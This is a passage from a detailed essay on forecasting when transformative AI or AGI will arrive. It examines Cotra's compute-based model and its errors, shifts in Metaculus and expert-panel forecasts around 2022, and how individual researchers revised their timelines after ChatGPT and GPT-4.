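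A related complaint is that the model has so many adjustable inputs that people can get any date they like from it. Kokotajlo recalled in 2025 that he had gone through Cotra's spreadsheet around the time it came out, changed each number to one he considered more accurate, and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method yields 2030 or 2050 equally well, people don't admit that the intuition comes first. Kokotajlo answered that, as he remembered it, working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he agreed that intuition still played a central part.

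Yudkowsky is right that the output can't settle a disagreement between people who choose different inputs. It can show them which input they disagree about, and some of the inputs are things that people can later measure. (Yudkowsky has also accused Open Philanthropy of promoting a convenient answer, which is a separate question from whether the method works.)

### How much depends on Moore's law?

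The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that the anchors mattered little because the whole model rested on the assumption that Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper computing, will continue. If computing keeps getting exponentially cheaper, people will eventually be able to afford any amount of it, even enough to rerun evolution.

The simplified table above mostly supports his point. If chips stopped improving in 2025 while spending and algorithms developed as Cotra expected, the medium-horizon model would still take 3 × 10³¹ operations, even after a thousandfold improvement in algorithms. At 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, that costs $75 trillion, several times what the United States produces in a year. The calculation would then give no date at all, rather than a later one such as 2060 or 2070.

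Alexander didn't think this was much of an objection. He argued that every forecast has background assumptions, including that no meteor hits Earth first, and that the model is still useful for calculating when the compute would be there if chips keep improving. Moore's law has also not failed so far. He gave Nostalgebraist more credit for a point, made almost in passing, about algorithmic progress. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this than on any other main part of the model, and her forecast for it relied mainly on a single paper about image recognition.

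The model also leaves out politics, as Epoch AI noted. Cotra didn't try to model events that might halt AI research. But the model treats compute as the bottleneck, and governments could control the chip industry fairly easily because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. If regulation delayed AI by twenty years, the forecast would look badly wrong even if every number in it were right. It is best read as an estimate of when AI would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed it down.

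### The number that was most wrong

In January 2023, Tom Davidson, also of Open Philanthropy, published a successor to Cotra's model in his *Takeoff speeds report*, crediting Shulman with many of the core ideas. Cotra had treated progress in chips and algorithms as trends that continue by themselves. In Davidson's model, AI systems gradually take over more of the research behind those trends, so progress accelerates before AI can do everything. According to Astral Codex Ten, this change moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

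In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with what had happened since 2020, using data from Epoch AI and the latest plans of AI companies. Cotra and Davidson had forecast spending and chip prices fairly well, and had more or less predicted the data center boom years before it began. But they had assumed that better algorithms would make compute about 30% more productive each year, and the new estimate was 200%. Over ten years, 30% annual growth multiplies productivity by 14, while 200% multiplies it by 59,000.

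The image recognition paper explains part of the error. In it, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019 the best method needed 44 times less, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress in her model, reasoning that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow, well-defined test, while nobody could directly measure progress toward a transformative model. She also said that many readers would want to change this assumption, and that some would change it in the other direction.

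According to Alexander, later research found that the apparent speed of algorithmic progress can vary by a factor of ten depending on the task. Researchers had already made most of the easy gains on AlexNet's problem, but much room for improvement remained at the frontier of AI. So Cotra started from a rate of progress that was too low for her purpose and then cut it by about half.

According to Crox's figures, *effective compute*, which combines the amount of compute with gains from better algorithms, grows by a factor of 10.7 a year. This is the product of a factor of about 3.6 from more compute and 3.0 from better algorithms. The gap between GPT-3 and the median of the genome anchor is ten orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, closing that gap takes 10 / log₁₀ g years.

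| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, starting from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 times | 24 | 2044 |
| 3.6 times | 18 | 2038 |
| 10.7 times | 9.7 | about 2030 |

Alexander uses 3.6 for the growth that Cotra and Davidson expected, but he gives the same figure for compute alone, so he may have mixed up the two. Cotra's trends for the medium horizon after 2025 multiply out to about 2.6. With either figure, her error in the growth rate changes the date much more than most arguments about the anchors. Multiplying the required compute by ten adds only about one year at the fastest rate and two and a half at the slowest.

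For the same reason, the strange anchors had little effect on the forecast. Alexander found that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days, barely changes the result.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had identified much of the problem in 2022. He argued that algorithms were improving faster than Cotra assumed, and his own version of the model gave a median of 2036. He also thought the model was overconfident because Cotra had entered the rates of progress as single numbers. If she had used a range for algorithmic progress, as she did for brain computation, the model would have assigned more probability to early dates. It assigned less than 10% to dates as early as many forecasters' current medians.

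When Crox ran Davidson's model with the corrected inputs, it predicted AGI in about 2030. As of December 2026 the world economy is growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not arrived. So far people have been able to check only some of the model's inputs, for 2020 to 2025. The compute that transformative AI needs is still an estimate from biology, and the growth rate partly reflects companies' spending plans, which they may not be able to sustain. Alexander notes that 2030 fits the current mood among forecasters, but this supports the date only modestly, because those forecasters have been watching the same growth in compute and algorithms that went into the calculation.

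## How far did forecasting platforms and expert panels move, and when?

Cotra published both of her forecasts and explained why they differed, so it's easy to see what changed her mind. Forecasting platforms and surveys cover many more people but are harder to interpret, because a group's median can also move when new people join or when people read a question differently. Metaculus has the most detailed record of the platforms, and most of the fall in its forecast dates for AGI came in the spring and summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30. The forecasts of AI researchers as a whole barely moved until 2023.

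### The two Metaculus questions

People who quote Metaculus on AGI usually mean one of two questions. Anthony (2020), a Metaculus user, wrote the first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested*, and Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces its criteria. The second omits "weakly" and has stricter criteria. The prediction site Manifold copied it and gives the details in *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*.

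| One system must be able to | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation | Pass a Turing test good enough for the Loebner Silver Prize | Pass a two-hour test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose it |
| Answer questions | Score 90% on Winograd schemas (ambiguous pronouns) | Average 90% on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), with at least 75% in each |
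| Solve problems | Reach the 75th percentile on SAT math from pictures of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT exams | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first try |
| Act | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions |

Developers can't just bundle four specialized programs together, because the system has to be able to do things like explain how it solved an exam question. A credible statement that the system meets the criteria is enough, and developers don't have to demonstrate it in public.

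Metaculus users enter a curve of probabilities over possible dates. The platform combines the curves into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. It sorts the forecasts from oldest to newest and weights the nth in proportion to e^√n. If 354 people have answered, the newest 24 forecasts count for about as much as the other 330 combined. This keeps the median up to date, but it also lets a few dozen people move it a long way in a week.

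### From 2050 to 2026

The table combines readings recorded at the time. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gives the predicted dates as they stood in early 2020, spring 2022 and spring 2023. Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) noted the drop in April 2022, and commenters on the post looked up earlier highs and lows. New Savanna's blog post *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) tracked the forecast for the weaker question from April to December.

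| Date of reading | Weaker question | Stronger question |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | – |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Early spring 2022 | October 2042 | mid-2057 |
| April 12, 2022 | 2036 | – |
| April 21, 2022 | January 2032 | – |
| June 19, 2022 | January 2029 | – |
| July 2022 | March 2029 | June 2036 |
| September 2022 | – | July 2043 |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
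| December 9, 2022 | October 2027 | – |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| Late October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| 2026, after mid-May | September 2027 | November 2030 |

On April 12, Leong saw a forecast of 2036 and called it a six-year drop. That implies an earlier forecast of about 2042, which is consistent with The Decoder's figure of October 2042. There is no similar check on the mid-2057 figure for the stronger question.

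Between the springs of 2022 and 2023, the median date for the weaker question became about 17 years earlier. About 14 years of that shift had happened by October 31, 2022, a month before ChatGPT's release. The median date for the stronger question became about 26 years earlier, with 17 years of the shift happening by the same date. ChatGPT itself had little immediate effect. New Savanna's blogger checked the weaker question nine days after the release and concluded that if ChatGPT had "moved the needle", it wasn't by much.

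The months after ChatGPT look more important when measured by the time left rather than in calendar years. In early April 2022, the median forecast put weakly general AI about 20 years away. By the end of October it was five or six years away, and by spring 2023 less than three. Someone planning alignment research had already lost most of the expected time before ChatGPT, and then lost about half of what remained, though about six months of that second loss was time passing. The median for the stronger question moved another eight or nine years earlier in this period.

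The Decoder says the community's forecast for weakly general AI moved about 25 years earlier between January 2020 and 2023. This is correct but a bit misleading, because the starting forecast of 2050 came from about 20 people, compared with 747 in 2023, and the median had already fallen to 2032 by August 2020, soon after GPT-3. It then rose by 15 years before falling again, and in 2023 it was only about six years earlier than in August 2020.

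Between spring 2023 and October 2025, the medians moved later again, by almost two years for the weaker question and more than a year and a half for the stronger one. The latest Metaculus medians are September 2027 for the weaker question and November 2030 for the stronger one. The stronger median has fallen since October 2025, mostly because users now put less probability on late dates. In October 2025, they gave a one-in-four chance that such a system would arrive after June 2045, and by the 2026 reading that date had moved to October 2036. The date by which they saw a one-in-four chance of arrival moved only from October 2028 to March 2028.

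A March 2023 LessWrong discussion, *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, shows how easily people can read too much into such a series. One user fitted a straight line to the stronger question's history and found the predicted date getting earlier by 5.5 years per year. If that trend continued, the predicted date would match the current date on October 9, 2025. Using only the data from 2022 onward gave a rate of 16 years per year and a match on October 31, 2023. Another commenter saw a single steep fall in early 2022 followed by a fairly flat stretch, and this reading has held up much better.

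### What came out in 2022

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) connects the April drop to three announcements from late March and early April. Chinchilla showed that developers had been using their compute inefficiently. OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, a new image generator. Google announced PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters that could explain jokes and solved more than half of a set of grade-school word problems when researchers had it write out its steps.

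In May, DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could do 604 tasks, including playing Atari games, captioning images and controlling a robot arm. It was about 0.2% of PaLM's size and wasn't especially good at many of the tasks, but it was unusually relevant to the weaker Metaculus question. One forecaster said his main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in a single system. His forecast had been 2034 when the community's was 2042, and he moved it to 2026 because of Gato. Part of that change came from greater confidence that somebody would build the particular kind of system the question describes, and had little to do with how close AGI was.

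At the end of June, Google published Minerva, a version of PaLM trained further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva was the biggest surprise of the year for forecasters who had made checkable predictions. Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers who had advised Karnofsky in 2016, had organized a forecasting contest in 2021 with prizes for accuracy. Competitors predicted the best scores AI models would reach on several benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, a set of high school competition problems.

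| Benchmark | Average forecast for June 2022 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% (Minerva) |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.6% (Chinchilla) |

The best score on MATH was about 7% when the contest began. Forecasters expected it to pass 50% in 2025, about three years later than Minerva did. The faster-than-expected progress was mostly in language models. Progress was slower than expected on another of the contest's benchmarks, which measured how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering.

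Steinhardt's contest is better evidence than the Metaculus medians that people had good reason to shorten their timelines. Its forecasters gave numbers in advance, and within a year those numbers were clearly too low. But the contest only showed that models were improving at exams faster than expected. Someone who thought AGI depended on abilities that exams don't test could accept the result and keep the same timeline.

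Forecasts of this kind have improved since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecasts in a later survey were mostly right for benchmarks related to AI research. Most participants already expected AGI soon, and half expected HLMI by 2030.

Metaculus users didn't react to the 2022 results in proportion to how surprising they were. The median forecast on the weaker AGI question was early March 2029 a week before Minerva and late March 2029 a few days after it. The median had moved much more in April, when it fell, although Scott Alexander didn't think that month's announcements were bigger than GPT-3 or the first DALL-E. He found it strange that they had halved the forecast time remaining until AGI when, by his count, there had been four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade.

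The rise in 2021 is also hard to justify. If nothing much happens for a year, a forecaster should move to a slightly later date, but the median moved 15 years later in 14 months. One of Leong's commenters wondered whether people were disappointed that OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. In the March 2023 discussion, a participant remembered 2021 as a year full of research supporting the case for scaling. The users seem to have overreacted to the gap between famous model releases, so part of the fall in 2022 may have just corrected the previous year's mistake.

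### New forecasters or new opinions?

Basil Halperin, commenting on Leong's post, asked whether existing forecasters had changed their minds or new ones with shorter timelines had joined. The number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, and another commenter counted about 60 arrivals in a few days. The weighting formula gives the newest 60 of 354 forecasts about 83% of the total weight. If the newcomers forecast last, they could have produced nearly all of the April drop without anyone else changing their forecast. Alexander added that many of the site's AI forecasters read LessWrong, where the mood had become much gloomier that month.

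Nobody seems to have published a breakdown that would settle this, but a separate question gives some indirect evidence. In Metaculus' *As of July 1, 2022, when will top forecasters expect the first* (2020), users tried to predict what AGI date the site's best forecasters would give two years later. The answer was June 2030, close to the weaker question's median of March 2029 at the time. If the top forecasters had roughly the same target in mind, the short dates didn't come only from excited newcomers.

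The users had expected the top forecasters to say May 2035, and had given only a 25% chance to a date before May 2031. The question stayed open until April 26, 2022, after most of April's drop, yet most users still did not predict where opinion would be in July.

### What the criteria leave out

Ryan Carey, a safety researcher, warned readers of Leong's post that the four tasks in the weaker question were "already almost solved" and would not be enough to automate all human work. A system that chats well, solves SAT problems and navigates one old video game could still be useless for running a company or a laboratory. The weaker question's median was therefore not a forecast of when AGI would arrive, though people quoted it as one, and sometimes as the date of the end of the world.

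The criteria can also mislead in the opposite direction. The weaker question was still unresolved in the 2026 reading, although language models were already proving open conjectures in mathematics. To resolve it, developers must show or credibly state that one system can do all four tasks, including learning *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play, and the leading companies have little reason to try. The median therefore partly reflects whether forecasters expect anyone to attempt the test.

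Similarly, the stronger question includes a robot that builds a model car, which may be why its median stayed in the 2030s for so long after language models became good at most of its other tasks. The wording also seems to have changed. Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every MMLU subject, while a copy from February 2026, in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, mentions only the 90% average. Without the minimum for each subject, the bar is slightly lower, although a system that averages 90% would probably do quite well in every subject anyway.

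Metaculus's forecasts don't fit together very well either. Its latest median forecast is that the first superintelligent AI will appear 28 months after weakly general AI. Adding this to the September 2027 median for weakly general AI gives January 2030, ten months before the median for passing the stronger test. The same calculation with October 2025's medians gave a gap of almost three years. Medians don't add up exactly, and far fewer people answered the superintelligence question. But a superintelligent AI should be able to pass the stronger test, including assembling a model car, so at least some of these dates must be wrong.

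Metaculus has a good record on closed questions, but a weaker one on those about AI. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. It compared Metaculus with a simple formula that predicts events from how often they have happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions but by only 0.88 on the AI ones.

### Samotsvety, a panel that kept its members

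Forecasts outside Metaculus also moved earlier. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted and staff checked, found this shift in surveys, prediction platforms and models based on compute. They think the agreement between methods strengthens the signal, but warn that there are almost no settled AGI forecasts to calibrate against. The groups moved by very different amounts, and these differences help distinguish people changing their minds from new members joining.

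Samotsvety is a small team of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on geopolitical and technological questions that settle within a year. In 2022, its members gave a 32% chance of AGI by late 2042. When they met again on January 21, 2023, after ChatGPT but before GPT-4, they gave a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041 and 63% by 2050 (Samotsvety, 2023). They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a person in the top 5% for general knowledge who could consult experts.

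Almost the same people took part both times, so new members can't explain much of the change. The estimate for roughly the same year rose from about one in three to one in two, which doubles the odds. The change on Metaculus was much larger. There, the time remaining until the median date for the weaker question fell by three quarters in seven months.

The 2041 figure is also an average, made later by two members' forecasts. The eight members' individual medians were 2034, 2035, 2037, 2037, 2039, 2039, 2050 and 2060, and the midpoint of these is 2038.

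The members said their forecasts changed partly because they had spent a lot of time using the latest systems and had seen other people build new applications on them. They also cited Microsoft's negotiations over another large investment in OpenAI, and a change in their own method. Earlier, they had relied more on general rules for estimating the chance of something that has never happened before. By 2023 most of them were trying to imagine AI progress year by year, including how a war over Taiwan would affect it. Some of the change in their forecasts therefore came from the new method rather than from new AI capabilities.

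### Why the superforecasters stayed near 2060

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament over four months in 2022, ending on October 31. It recruited 80 superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 89 experts on AI and other risks. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasoning and could win prizes for persuading others. They saw the same AI announcements that spring and summer as the Metaculus users did.

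*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports the XPT's results on AI. The main question described an "advanced AI" that could pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*. Another asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would agree that AGI exists.

| | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
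|---|---|---|---|
| Median date of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 | 2046 |
| Chance Bostrom affirms AGI by 2030 | 1% | 3% | 9% |
| Chance Bostrom affirms AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 45.5% | 46% |
| Chance of AGI by 2070 (asked separately afterward) | 13% | 25% | 20% |

(Only five to nine AI experts answered the first three questions, so their numbers are rough.)

Hadshar places the bar for advanced AI between the two Metaculus questions. On the day the tournament closed, the Metaculus medians for those questions were 2028 and 2040, so the superforecasters' date was at least 20 years later than the definitions would suggest. As participants discussed their forecasts during the tournament, the spread of the superforecasters' median dates shrank by 38%, while the spread among AI experts grew by 35%.

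The teams discussed the impressive progress of language models and the possibility that scaling laws would continue to hold. Forecasters who gave later dates answered that the others were giving too much weight to the last few years, and that new breakthroughs might be necessary. Superforecasters often do well by assuming that the world will change slowly, which usually works for questions about elections or wars over the next year but may work badly for a technology whose inputs are growing exponentially.

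The answers also depended heavily on the question. In the separate survey, AGI meant cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or an equally profound change. That is a higher bar than advanced AI. But about 38% of the superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, while only about 26% gave it at least an even chance by 2070, a deadline just two years earlier, so some of them evidently didn't have a settled view.

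Bostrom's 1% forecast now looks too low, though it could still turn out to be right. By 2026, Metaculus users saw a one-in-four chance that a system would pass their stronger test before April 2028.

### AI researchers moved after ChatGPT

AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences three times about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The surveys were nearly identical, which makes them the best record of how opinion changed in the field as a whole. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) compares the results. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, while "full automation of labor" means that they can do every occupation better and more cheaply.

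| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Metaculus users had mostly shifted to earlier dates before ChatGPT, but the wider field had not. Researchers gave almost the same date for HLMI in 2022 as in 2016, even though GPT-3, PaLM and Gato had come out in between. They answered the 2022 survey just after the Metaculus median had fallen by more than a decade. Their own date then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months that included ChatGPT and GPT-4.

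New respondents probably don't explain this change. AI Impacts drew on two conferences in 2022 and on six publication venues in 2023, but in the preprint of the same paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) checked the participants from the original two and found that their opinions were very similar to everyone else's. About 15% of the people they contacted took part, and tests for bias found no large effect. (The preprint also explains why some sources give 2059 for the 2022 survey. AI Impacts later cleaned the data slightly differently and got 2060.)

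The question's wording affected the forecasts more than ChatGPT did. In 2023, the half of respondents who named the year by which HLMI had a 50% chance put it 17 years away, while the half who gave its probability by certain years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weight the two groups equally in every survey, so the wording doesn't create the 13-year change, but the 2047 forecast combines answers of about 2040 and 2057. The 69-year gap between HLMI and full automation of labor is even stranger, since a machine that can do every task should also be able to do every job.

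The researchers also changed their minds much less about particular abilities. Across 32 specific tasks, from folding laundry to writing a hit song, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average between 2022 and 2023, and it moved later for 11 of them. They expected most of these tasks within about ten years, so there was little room for the dates to move 13 years earlier. Still, many respondents seem to have revised their general sense of how close human-level AI was without revising a detailed picture of how it would come about.

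The surveys are better evidence of what AI researchers believed than of when AGI will arrive. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the predictions with events. The 2016 panel looked very good, with six milestones coming earlier than its median dates and six later. The 2022 panel did badly. It expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series until 2027, but a program had already played that well in 2019. Three months after the survey ended, ChatGPT reached five milestones that the panel had thought were four to ten years away.

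Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a distance that sounded reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard task, whatever year they were asked. This would make the 2016 panel's accuracy partly luck. The HLMI answers don't fit this pattern exactly, since the distance fell from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023.

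## What did ChatGPT and GPT-4 change for individual researchers?

The AI Impacts surveys show that AI researchers' forecasts changed after ChatGPT, but the survey medians don't show why individual researchers changed their minds. A few people in the safety community published their own estimates over several years, often with reasons. Their estimates can help show whether each person's view changed because of ChatGPT, because of GPT-4, or long before either.

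### What was new

ChatGPT had more than a million users within a week of its release, according to AIwire's *OpenAI's New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022). OpenAI (2022) said in its announcement that it had started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training early that year, months before the release. People then wrote sample conversations for the model to imitate, playing both the user and the assistant. Others ranked several possible replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings to reward the model for replies people preferred. ChatGPT still gave confident wrong answers, and it could say it didn't know the answer to a question, then answer correctly when the question was reworded.

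OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than GPT-3.5, in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the two models on exams written for people and on standard AI benchmarks.

| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 10th percentile | 90th percentile |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th percentile | 88th percentile |
| GRE, quantitative | 25th percentile | 80th percentile |
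| AP Calculus BC (graded 1 to 5) | 1 | 4 |
| MMLU | 70.0% | 86.4% |
| HumanEval (short Python programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th percentile | below 5th percentile |
| AMC 10 (school math contest, out of 150) | 36 | 30 |

Forecasters in Steinhardt's 2021 contest expected the best MMLU score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. GPT-4 scored 23 points higher three months before then.

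The bar exam result got the most attention. Three months earlier, *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) had found an earlier OpenAI model about 17% behind human test-takers on the multiple-choice section. But GPT-4's reported 90th-percentile score was too generous. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) describes a reanalysis by Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups and put it at the 68th percentile of July test-takers and the 45th percentile of those who qualified as attorneys. On the written sections, it reached only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys. This was still a big improvement for one generation of models, but far from enough to replace lawyers.

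The report's predictions of GPT-4's performance are less famous, but may matter more to forecasters. The scaling laws of 2020 predicted a model's loss but not its abilities. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute, and its success rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth. Both predictions were accurate. But the second method worked only for problems that even the small models solved occasionally, given enough attempts. It could not have predicted when a model would first do something that all smaller models fail at, as GPT-3 did with arithmetic, and many of the abilities that AGI needs may be of this kind.

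OpenAI also kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so although someone using Cotra's model could see that GPT-4 was good, they had to guess where it fell on her compute scale.

### Two published records

The AI Futures Project has collected the past forecasts of two of its members, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

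| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Median for AGI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2018 | about 2070 (inferred) | 52 |
| Kokotajlo | Early 2020 | about 2050 (inferred) | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2020 | 2030 ("point of no return") | 10 |
| Kokotajlo | August 2021 | 2029 | 8 |
| Kokotajlo | December 2022 | 2027 | 5 |
| Lifland | 2021 | 2060 | 39 |
| Lifland | July 2022 | 2050 | 28 |
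| Lifland | January 2024 | 2038 | 14 |

Kokotajlo's median moved 43 years earlier in under five years, and 41 of those years came before ChatGPT.

His first three entries are rougher than they look. He gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040 in 2018 and a 40% chance in early 2020. He didn't state a median either time, so the group guessed the medians from those numbers. If he had thought the chance was the same every year, his medians would have been about 2061 and 2047, so the drop between them could easily be 14 years instead of 20.

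The 2030 figure was a median for the point of no return, when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, rather than for AGI. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo (2020) argued that people planning safety work should care most about this point. It could come well before AI takes control of anything, for example if a developer is about to deploy a dangerous system, nobody has solved alignment, and other developers are close behind. In *How Roodman's GWP model translates to TAI timelines*, he wrote that it was reasonably likely to come several years before transformative AI, though it could also come several years after. The 2030 median was therefore compatible with a median for AGI somewhat later in the 2030s.

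But by August 2021 Kokotajlo was giving 2029 for AGI itself, so most of the fall happened within about eighteen months of early 2020. GPT-3 and Cotra's draft report both came out in that period. He later said that in 2020 he had compared about half a dozen ways of forecasting AGI, including polls of AI scientists and stock market prices, and that the more he thought about the others, the worse they looked next to Cotra's. One of the others was David Roodman's extrapolation of world economic growth. Kokotajlo used a ruler on Roodman's chart to read off a median of about 2037 for transformative AI, but he advised against relying on the model because its forecast kept moving later. The date it gave for infinite growth was 2010 with data up to 1970 and 2047 with data up to 2019.

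ChatGPT had little left to change. In 2021 Kokotajlo had written a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI in which chatbots were central. In December 2022 he said that ChatGPT's reception put the world roughly on the path he had described, and that he had actually expected the public models to be a bit better by then. He had joined OpenAI that year, but said that most of the move to 2027 came from public information, not from what he had seen inside the company. His median was still 2027 in January 2024, after GPT-4. (It later moved out to about 2030 before coming in again, as AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) partly records.)

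In 2021 Lifland put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, which was close to Karnofsky's view. He discounted the short timelines of people in AI safety because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field. In July 2022 he moved his estimate to 2050 because he and the other forecasters had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. His next recorded estimate, from January 2024, was 2038.

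That last step is the largest in his series, and it halved the time he thought was left. GPT-4 probably contributed, but he doesn't remember exactly why he moved. He suggests faster progress than he expected, "e.g. GPT-4", and perhaps a delayed reaction to Cotra's shorter timelines of August 2022. The two records are eighteen months apart and his memory of his reasons is vague, so nobody can say how much of the change was due to OpenAI's models.

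### A skeptic who tried ChatGPT

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett offered to bet against people with short timelines, and he became known for expecting AGI to take a long time. That December he published *Updating my AI timelines*, which gave a median of about 2047 for transformative AI. He counted AI as transformative only once the world economy grew more than 30% in a year or something equally significant happened, and he thought AI could be very capable and dangerous well before then.

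His first reason was his experience with language models, including ChatGPT. He had believed they would have great difficulty with long chains of reasoning, where one wrong step ruins everything after it. He now thought this was about as hard as summarizing a document, which models were already getting better at. He attributed the change in his view to his earlier ignorance of what existing models could do, not to major new abilities in GPT-3.5.

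Barnett explained in the comments that GPT-3 had often given incoherent replies when he tried to hold a conversation with it. After ChatGPT he realized that he had been bad at writing prompts, and he called it a stronger reason to change his mind than almost anything else he had seen from a language model. ChatGPT probably affected many people this way, by showing them much of what researchers who were good at prompting GPT-3 had already seen.

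It is hard to tell from the discussion how much of the improvement was real. One reader had found that an older model often failed at puzzles such as whether a window would still break if only one of two boys had thrown a rock at it, while ChatGPT handled them well. But when someone else tried two such puzzles on several models, two older ones did exactly as well as a newer one.

Barnett also had reasons other than ChatGPT. He had built a forecasting model with a median of 2037, and he had come to take seriously that companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on a training run. He now expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20. He also gave some weight to how almost everyone else was shortening their timelines.

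### People it didn't move

Some people who replied to Barnett hadn't changed their estimates. One, with a median between 2032 and 2042, thought ChatGPT made AI look more dangerous but no closer. Another thought AGI was much further away than most LessWrong users believed and might never come, and complained that at the end of 2022 no GPT model could order a USB stick online. Kokotajlo answered that he expected models to do this fine by 2024. That prediction was too optimistic. Cotra wrote in early 2025 that she had expected by then to have an AI product good enough to book her flights and do simple shopping, but that AI agents were still useless to her.

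Yudkowsky was even less impressed. In December 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he could be wrong, but guessed that scaling up ChatGPT would not be enough for AGI and that it would take "surprisingly" long from there. He meant that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten, in about 2028. Five years earlier, he had made his even-odds bet on human extinction by 2030. So one of the best-known skeptics of ChatGPT as a route to AGI still had some of the shortest timelines in the community.

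Others at MIRI reacted more strongly. MIRI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. Its timelines were already short, but for some staff the new models made it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. MIRI had argued along the same lines in 2017, when AlphaGo led it to lower its estimate of how many breakthroughs were still needed.

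In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected AGI, using a definition from Metaculus. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032, close to the Metaculus median for the stronger AGI question that spring. The mean was 14.6 years, largely because one person said 52. MIRI had published no such poll before, so these results can't show how far GPT-4 changed its researchers' estimates.

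### Four years, thirteen or forty

In November 2023, after GPT-4's release, three of the people who had thought hardest about timelines still disagreed by decades. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, brought together Cotra, Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil of Epoch for a three-hour written conversation. He asked when AI would be able to replace 99% of the fully remote jobs that existed in 2023. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

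This target excludes manual work and doesn't require companies to have replaced any workers yet, so it is easier to meet than the HLMI of the AI Impacts surveys. Cotra's answer comes to about 2036, four years earlier than the date she gave in August 2022 for transformative AI, but the change in the question could explain the whole difference.

Kokotajlo and Cotra both reasoned from compute, and their main difference was about how much AGI would need. Cotra's 2020 report had put a lot of weight on expensive training with long tasks. Kokotajlo thought a developer could do nearly all the training on short tasks and add a small amount of long ones at the end. As an example, he gave 100 trillion data points that last about a second each and 100 million that last a million seconds. Each group adds up to 10¹⁴ seconds, so the average data point takes

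(10¹⁴ + 10¹⁴) / (10¹⁴ + 10⁸) ≈ 2 seconds.

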